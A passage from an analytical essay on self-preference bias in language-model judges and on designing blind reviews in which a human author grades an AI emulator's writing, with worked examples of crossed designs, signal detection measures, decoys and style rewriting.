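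The effect also appeared with research proposals, which are closer to what an emulator would produce. The ten models wrote 90 proposals, and another model rewrote them all in a more uniform style. The "own" label then raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale. It raised ratings of novelty and excitement but slightly lowered ratings of feasibility.

Earlier label tests had mixed results. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on pairs of news summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to preferring the summary labelled as their own in one collection of articles, but not clearly in another. Llama 2 showed no clear change in either. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each medical answer, self-preference fell by 0.094 positions, less than a tenth of its size under blind review. Ansari's labels were the models' names, whereas Chae's referred directly to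 the judge. A model may not link its commercial name to itself, or it may respond to the reputations of all the models named.

### What happens when the style changes

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to make it harder for models acting as judges to recognise their own text. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices, then judged pairs of answers in which one was right and the other wrong. DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the five, judged its own answer better in 73% of comparisons, when it was actually better in 66%. When a judge's own answer was wrong, the judge was more likely to prefer that answer if it recognised the answer as its own.

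The researchers then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges recognised their own answers less often and became more likely to choose the correct rival answer. The edits didn't seem to make the answers worse, since human raters found the original and edited versions equal in quality across 500 examples. The edits changed preferences much less when the judges compared two other models' answers.

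Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement to reduced recognition, but the experiment doesn't separate recognition from predictability. Replacing a word the model would normally write with a synonym usually makes the text less predictable to the model as well as harder for it to recognise.

Next, the judge paraphrased its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Self-preference and recognition both rose, whereas self-preference should have fallen further if style were its main cause. With the difference in style gone, the judge apparently relied on whether it agreed with the answer. The paraphrase may also have weakened the rival's reasoning, since the judge was restating an argument for a conclusion it had rejected.

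Another of their experiments set style against agreement. It paired the rival's correct choice with an explanation written by the judge, and the judge's wrong choice with an explanation written by the rival. The three stronger judges became more likely to select the correct choice, even though it contradicted their original answer. Familiar wording may not be the only reason, because the judge's explanation may also differ from the rival's in content.

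Chen and colleagues took a more thorough approach and had a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both answers in the same new style, which was "attractive" for some comparisons and humorous for others. The table gives the bias in percentage points, calculated as the win rate the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives them.

| Judge | New style | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|
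| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The bias fell by 30% to 61% after rewriting. A software measure of meaning showed little change in content, which suggests that style contributed to the original bias. But rewriting can also narrow the gap in quality between weak and strong answers. Suppose a weak judge guesses at random, and the panel prefers its answers 32% of the time before rewriting and 43% afterwards. The measured bias would fall from 18 points to 7 without any change in how the judge responds to its own style. This matters less for the larger models, but their bias was small to begin with.

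Using several judges also helped in Pombal's experiments. On coding, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from about 20 to about 4 when five models from different families voted. The committee was still more lenient toward GPT-5's failures than other models' failures, partly because the judges tended to miss the same faults. In a separate test on following instructions, asking the judges to reason longer did not reduce self-preference.

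### What carries over to a human original

The model experiments give good reason to measure familiarity, recognition and labels separately when people review imitations of their own writing. Researchers would also need to account for agreement, which was still a likely cause of bias after Mahbub and Feng made the styles alike.

Comparing different judges' scores for the same text also helps when an original reviews an emulator's paper. If the original gives the emulator's paper 8 out of 10 and a stranger's paper 6, the emulator's paper may be better. If other competent reviewers give the same two papers 7 and 6, the original favors the emulator's paper by one point more than they do. That extra point could come from familiar wording, shared beliefs or expertise that the other reviewers lack.

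A model's perplexity, however, is not a feeling of ease, and none of these experiments shows that low perplexity produces anything like the pleasant feeling that Schwarz's theory depends on. A weak link between perplexity and a model's verdicts therefore doesn't show that fluency has little influence on people. Even if the link were strong, its cause might differ from the one in people.

In most of these experiments, the writer and judge were also the same model, whereas an emulator is a machine and its original is a person. Awuni's experiment is a closer parallel, because the judges favoured related models by 6.7 points without seeing any of their own output. But related models often share training data and methods, while an emulator may reproduce its original's phrasing more faithfully than the reasoning behind it.

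## A review that tells sound reasoning from familiar style, worked with numbers

When an original grades an emulator's ordinary output, the reasoning is already in familiar wording, so the grades can't show whether the original approved of the reasoning or the wording. A crossed design separates the two. Half the arguments are sound and half contain a planted error. Within each group, half are written in the original's style and half in a neutral one. The original accepts or rejects each text without knowing where it came from.

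The acceptance rates in this example are invented, and the rest of the section uses them throughout.

| | Sound | Flawed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original's style | 85% | 45% | 65% |
| Neutral style | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| **Average** | **80%** | **35%** | |

The style effect is the difference between the row averages, 65 − 50 = 15 points. The soundness effect is the difference between the column averages, 80 − 35 = 45 points. Soundness affects this original's judgments three times as much as style does, which is respectable. But familiar wording adds 20 points to a flawed argument's chances and only 10 to a sound one's.

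Psychologists have long used the same design to study belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes the 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and others that made the design popular. People accepted 92% of the arguments with believable conclusions ("some addictive things are not cigarettes"), whether or not the arguments were valid. When the conclusions were unbelievable ("some cigarettes are not addictive"), they accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones. On average, believability raised acceptance by 65 percentage points and validity raised it by 19.

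An effect of that size could easily obscure a 15-point style effect. The sound and flawed versions of an argument should therefore reach the same conclusion, with the flawed version's error in one of the steps. Otherwise the original could tell the versions apart by which conclusion they already believe.

### How the worse reasoner comes first

Suppose a developer has two emulators. Emulator A writes in the original's style and reasons soundly 60% of the time. Emulator B writes neutrally and reasons soundly 70% of the time. The original accepts

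A: 0.60 × 85% + 0.40 × 45% = 51% + 18% = 69%

B: 0.70 × 75% + 0.30 × 25% = 52.5% + 7.5% = 60%

The review ranks A first, although B reasons better. B would have to be sound 88% of the time to match A's score. The developer also gets a worse set of approved texts from A. The original accepts 69 of every 100 texts from A, and 18 of those 69 (26%) are flawed, compared with 12.5% of the texts it accepts from B.

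Putting both emulators into the same style would correct the order, provided that the rewriting left their reasoning alone.

| How the original sees the texts | Accepts from A | Accepts from B |
|---|---|---|
| As each emulator wrote them | 69% | 60% |
| All in the neutral style | 55% | 60% |
| All in the original's style | 69% | 73% |

The gap is only 4 or 5 points in the corrected rows, although the emulators differ by 10 in soundness. The gap is smaller because the original still accepts some flawed arguments and rejects some sound ones.

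### Leniency and discernment

An original who accepts more texts in their own style might be more lenient towards them, or worse at telling the good ones from the bad. Signal detection theory offers a way to measure these separately. It assumes that each argument gives the reader some impression of strength, that sound arguments give a stronger impression on average, and that the reader accepts whatever exceeds a threshold. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, give the formulas:

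d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

H is the share of sound arguments that the reader accepts, and F is the share of flawed arguments that the reader accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 85% becomes 1.036. Discernment, d′, is the distance between the average sound argument and the average flawed one, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the reader's threshold for accepting an argument, relative to the midpoint between those two averages. A negative c means the reader is lenient.

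| Style | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original's | 1.036 | −0.126 | 1.16 | −0.46 |
| Neutral | 0.674 | −0.674 | 1.35 | 0 |

Most of the style effect in the example is leniency. Discernment also falls, but by less than the raw percentages suggest. The gap between acceptance rates for sound and flawed arguments is 50 points in the neutral style and 40 in the original's. If only the threshold had moved, the original would have accepted about 87% of the sound arguments and 41% of the flawed ones, and the gap would still have shrunk to 46 points, because acceptance has less room to rise from 75% than from 25%. Trippas and colleagues warn that analysts who compare raw gaps can mistake this shrinkage for a loss of judgement.

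These formulas assume that impressions of strength vary as much among flawed arguments as among sound ones. Reviewers can check this by adding a confidence rating to each verdict. But the later meta-analysis by Trippas and colleagues, of 22 studies and 993 people, found no systematic departure from the assumption, and they concluded that yes-or-no verdicts are enough. They also found that believable conclusions don't generally change people's discernment, though the effect seems to depend on reasoning ability. If familiar style works like a believable conclusion, it is more likely to make most people lenient than to change their discernment, though an expert original could be an exception.

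The criterion can't distinguish a lower threshold from a stronger impression, because both fit the same data equally well, as Singmann and Kellen (2014) point out in *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning*. The −0.46 might mean that the original sets a lower threshold for familiar prose, or that familiar prose makes every argument feel stronger. Singmann and Kellen doubt that people change their threshold from one item to the next, which the original would have to do in a mixed batch, where the style changes from text to text. Their doubt therefore favours the stronger impression, which the theory of processing fluency would also predict.

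If so, asking the original to be stricter would not help much. If they raised their threshold by 0.46 standard deviations for every text, they would accept 72% of sound texts and 28% of unsound ones in their own style, and 59% and 13% in the neutral style. They would no longer be lenient towards their own style, but the style effect would still average 14 points.

### What the measurement costs

With n texts in each of the four cells, the standard error of the style effect is

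½ × √[(0.85 × 0.15 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ n] = ½ × √(0.75 ÷ n)

With 20 texts per cell, the standard error is 9.7 points, so a review of 80 texts could easily estimate a true effect of 15 points as anything from −4 to 34. It would have only about a one in three chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level. With 80 texts per cell, the standard error falls to 4.8 points and the chance of detection rises to 87%, but the original must then read 320 texts.

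In a trial at the *British Medical Journal*, reviewers with no special training spent an average of 108.5 minutes on a manuscript, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. At that rate, one person would need about 580 hours, or more than fourteen working weeks, to review 320 papers. Reviewing 320 arguments of a page or less, at ten minutes each, would take about 53 hours. The drawback is that a short argument leaves less room for a personal style or a well-hidden gap.

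Even 320 texts are too few to show whether style affects discernment. The difference in d′ between the two styles is 0.19, and its standard error would be 0.31. Reducing the standard error to half the difference would take about 870 texts per cell. A single original can realistically find out whether they are lenient towards their own style, but not whether that style makes them slightly less discerning.

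It is safer for the original to see each argument once, in a style chosen at random, while other reviewers see the version that the original didn't. Showing the original every argument in both styles would save effort by cancelling out differences in difficulty between arguments, but the original would probably remember the argument the second time, and repetition makes claims more believable. The order of the texts should also be random, in case the grades drift as the original gets tired or practised.

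### Decoys with known errors

A decoy is a text in the original's style whose soundness the organisers already know. Decoys mixed in with A's real work show how often the original accepts sound and flawed arguments in that style, and organisers can do the same for B with neutral texts. They can then work backwards from the acceptance rates:

share sound = (acceptance rate − F) ÷ (H − F)

A: (69 − 45) ÷ (85 − 45) = 60%

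B: (60 − 25) ÷ (75 − 25) = 70%

This recovers the true figures without changing either emulator's text. It also works when an emulator always writes in one style, unlike the regressions that leaderboards use to adjust for style.

The method depends on the planted errors being as hard to spot as the emulator's own. Suppose the original accepts A's real errors 55% of the time but the planted ones only 45%. A's acceptance rate is then 73%, the formula estimates its soundness at 70%, and A appears to tie with B. This mismatch is quite likely because a faithful emulator copies the mistakes its original doesn't notice.

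Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, faced a similar problem when they used language models to plant errors in peer-reviewed papers. They made 713 paper-error pairs, each with an error that undermined one of the paper's main claims. The errors had to be well defined, relevant to the paper and hard to find, and inserting them couldn't leave traces that gave them away. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) addresses one kind of trace with a prompt for a wrong but plausible next step that matches the style and structure of the earlier steps. Neither method produces the original's characteristic errors. Mistakes that colleagues have found in the original's old drafts would come closer, although the original may remember the correction.

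The correction is also noisy. With 100 texts from each emulator and 80 decoys in each cell, the estimated difference in soundness between A and B has a standard error of about 19 points, nearly twice the true difference of 10. Decoys remove the bias on average, but they can't reliably show which emulator's reasoning is sounder when the difference is this small.

### Rewriting everything into one style

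The most direct safeguard is to rewrite every text in the same style, so that style can't favour any of them. The evidence from language models is mixed. As judges, they preferred their own answers less after synonym swaps, and after a third model rewrote both answers in a new style, but more after they paraphrased the rival's answer into their own style. Vogel's experiments suggest that rewriting has a limited benefit for people, because familiar ideas gained credibility even in new words.

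The main objection is that rewording can change meaning. An author may use "proxy" and "measure" for two different things, and an editor who treats them as synonyms will break the argument. An editor can also drop a "may" or an "only if", or swap the order of "every" and "some". If the neutral version has lost a qualification, the original author is right to mark it down, and part of the apparent style effect is really due to the change in meaning. The editor may also repair a planted error by accident, in which case the author is right to accept the "flawed" text.

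This objection applies to both the crossed design and the safeguard, since both present one argument in two styles. Rewriting that damages sound arguments inflates the measured style effect, while rewriting that repairs flawed ones reduces it. In the example, damage alone would explain the 10-point gap between the two versions of the sound arguments only if rewriting broke a quarter of the neutral versions. If rewriting repaired a fifth of the flawed neutral texts, the original would accept 35% of them instead of 25%, and the measured style effect would fall from 15 points to 10.

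In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three language models the first drafts of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, together with an expert's feedback. The models' edits shifted the essays further than the students' own revisions did, and the shift was still worrying when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps" America was not ready for such cars. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It dropped "perhaps" but kept the conclusion, which the new premise counts against.

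The feedback may have encouraged some content changes, and the study's measure of meaning probably also picks up some style. The models were small, and a stronger model with a stricter prompt might do better, but a reversed premise would ruin a review.

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked models to improve arguments, which invites larger changes than asking them to preserve the originals. When they examined one model's rewrites by hand, they found that it merged sentences, and in one set of essays a classifier counted about five to nine fewer sentences that stated a premise. When an essay contained references, the model sometimes invented more. It also left unchanged a poorly explained claim that GPS trackers could confuse a car into driving down stairs. Two reviewers who didn't know which version was which still preferred the rewrite 79% of the time. Rewriting can evidently make an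 argument more attractive without making it sounder. If only the neutral versions go through a model, this polish could cancel out the original author's preference for their own style, so both versions should go through the same process.

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), a proof checker repaired small slips, making 1,012 corrections to 400 proofs by the model o4-mini. For stronger models, such corrections often turned a failed proof into a correct one. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a less visible kind of repair. Models read definitions that the researchers had falsified, and in 78 cases two reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. The reasoning models seem to have filled in the missing part from what they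 already knew. A model that does this while rewriting could add the missing part to the text.

Paraphrasing instructions can make the model more likely to repair a planted error. The prompt in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* requires the model to preserve every piece of information and to make sure that "there are no logical gaps". If the planted error is a gap, the model can't do both.

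### Checking that the argument survived

Recent work on style rewriting measures rather coarsely whether meaning survives. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) reduced students' forum posts to a bullet summary of the content and a template of the structure. A model then rebuilt each post from these, using other students' posts as examples of style. The researchers trained classifiers on the rewritten posts and tested them on real ones. On three tasks, such as recognising a post's subject or how confused the student was, these classifiers scored at most 1.8 points lower than classifiers trained on real posts. This is good evidence that the topic and tone survived. But the test would miss the errors that matter most here, such as changing a necessary condition into a sufficient one, because they leave the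 post's subject unchanged.

Similarity scores have the same weakness. In *Small Is Enough*, rewrites towards one scientist's style scored 0.92 to 0.94 out of 1 for similarity of content, but these scores can reward a model for copying its input. The style had also hardly changed. A classifier gave the rewrites a probability of only 0.51 to 0.53 of being the scientist's own writing, where 0.5 is the dividing line. A review using such rewrites might find no style effect because the "own style" texts didn't sound like the scientist's own writing. Organisers therefore need to check the style of the rewrites as well as the argument.

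Computer code is easier to check than prose. When Mahbub and Feng restyled programs, they ran each new version on the same test cases as the old one and discarded the 2% whose output had changed. Prose arguments have no test cases, but a review could use the following substitute.

1. Before any rewriting, someone other than the original lists the argument's premises, the inference at each step, the conclusion and any planted error.
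2. A model writes both versions with the defined terms, hedges and logical words held fixed. *LGMT* (2026), a tool that tests models on reworded logic problems, takes a similar precaution. It rewords only the premises that need to change, because retranslating the whole problem could alter the others.
3. A second person, who hasn't seen the list, reconstructs the argument from each version and compares the result with the list. The error types in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) make a useful checklist. They include a wrong connective (such as "and" for "if"), a negation that has appeared or disappeared, swapped terms, and statements that the rewriter has invented or left out.
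4. Experts who don't know which version is which judge whether each is sound. The organisers discard any pair on which the verdicts differ.
5. Several readers who know the original's work say which version sounds more like it. One reader isn't enough, because the raters in the study by Li and colleagues often disagreed about which rewrite was closer to a writer's style.

If an argument is formal enough, software can do part of the third step. *LGMT* uses an automated prover called Z3 to confirm that two sets of logical formulas are equivalent. This doesn't guarantee that the translation between formulas and prose is correct, which is where most of the risk of error lies.

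Even if organisers audit 40 pairs and find no damage, the true rate of damage could still be as high as 7%. Discarding failed pairs also removes the arguments that depend most on exact wording, so the measured style effect applies only to arguments that can survive a paraphrase. In philosophy, that might exclude much of the interesting work. Once the grades are final, the original could help by comparing the two versions of an argument and pointing out any lost distinction that nobody else would recognise.

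### What to ask the original, and in what order

Asking good questions takes much less work than rewriting. A question about the weakest step, asked before the grade, makes the reviewer look for a particular fault instead of relying on an overall impression. Students who had to point to the most pleasant part of a picture lost their preference for familiar pictures, which is encouraging, though judging pictures is very different from judging research prose. More relevant is the finding that people often rejected their own bad arguments when they had to evaluate them as a stranger's.

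Asking for the weakest step also improves the data, because it shows whether an original who rejects a flawed text found the planted error or simply disliked the text. But every argument has a weakest step, so the question may make the original harsher towards sound work. An original who struggles to name a fault may also become more confident in a bad argument. Organisers can test for both effects by asking the question for a random half of the texts and comparing H and F between the halves. Two simpler remedies are less useful. Focusing on accuracy helps mainly when the reader already knows the answer, and a hard-to-read font lowered discernment from 0.92 to 0.51 in the experiment by Trippas and colleagues.

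Asking about likeness and soundness separately should at least stop the original from answering one question when the organisers meant the other. People gave different weight to clear print when judging truth than when judging beauty, which offers some support for this. But separate scales did little to help the crowdworkers in *Style Over Substance*. The soundness question should come before the likeness question for the whole batch, because asking about likeness prompts the original to wonder who wrote the text. The likeness ratings are useful even if they don't reduce bias, because they show whether the rewriting made a noticeable difference to the style.

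A recognition question should come last, when the original can no longer change a grade. The original marks each text they took for their own work or an imitation of it. The d′ formula also works here, with H as the share of own-style texts they mark and F as the share of neutral ones. A d′ near zero would mean the blinding worked. Even then, a style effect could still appear, as it did among the women in Mitterer's accent experiment who hadn't recognised their own voices.

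The answers are harder to interpret for individual texts. An original may not remember what they suspected 200 texts earlier, and may claim a text as their own because they thought it was good. If the style effect is larger among the texts they said they recognised, recognition might have raised the grades, or high grades might have led them to claim the texts.

### Reviewers who don't share the style

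Outside reviewers can show how much of the style effect is personal. Suppose competent outsiders judge the same texts and accept those in the original's style 5 percentage points more often. That style may be clearer than the neutral one, so only 10 of the original's 15 points need a personal explanation. The difference between the two effects is less certain than either effect alone, with a standard error of nearly 7 points if one outsider reads all 320 texts. Several outsiders can divide the reading, which the original can't do.

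Outside reviewers are an unreliable standard of soundness. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study that added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to BMJ reviewers. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and on average they found three or fewer of the nine errors. Training may not help much. Four trials with 616 reviewers, pooled in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, showed no overall improvement in review quality, though the results varied widely. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* adds that reviewers often disagree and may favour results that fit their own theories. Outsiders' dislike of the original's coined terms may also make the original's bias look larger than it is.

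Even so, outsiders are the only safeguard with a chance of catching a mistaken belief that the original and the emulator share. Rewriting, decoys and better questions all leave the original's beliefs in place, so an original who shares the emulator's mistake may name some other step as the weakest. A critic of the original's work is therefore more useful as an outside reviewer than a former student, even if the student writes nothing like the original.
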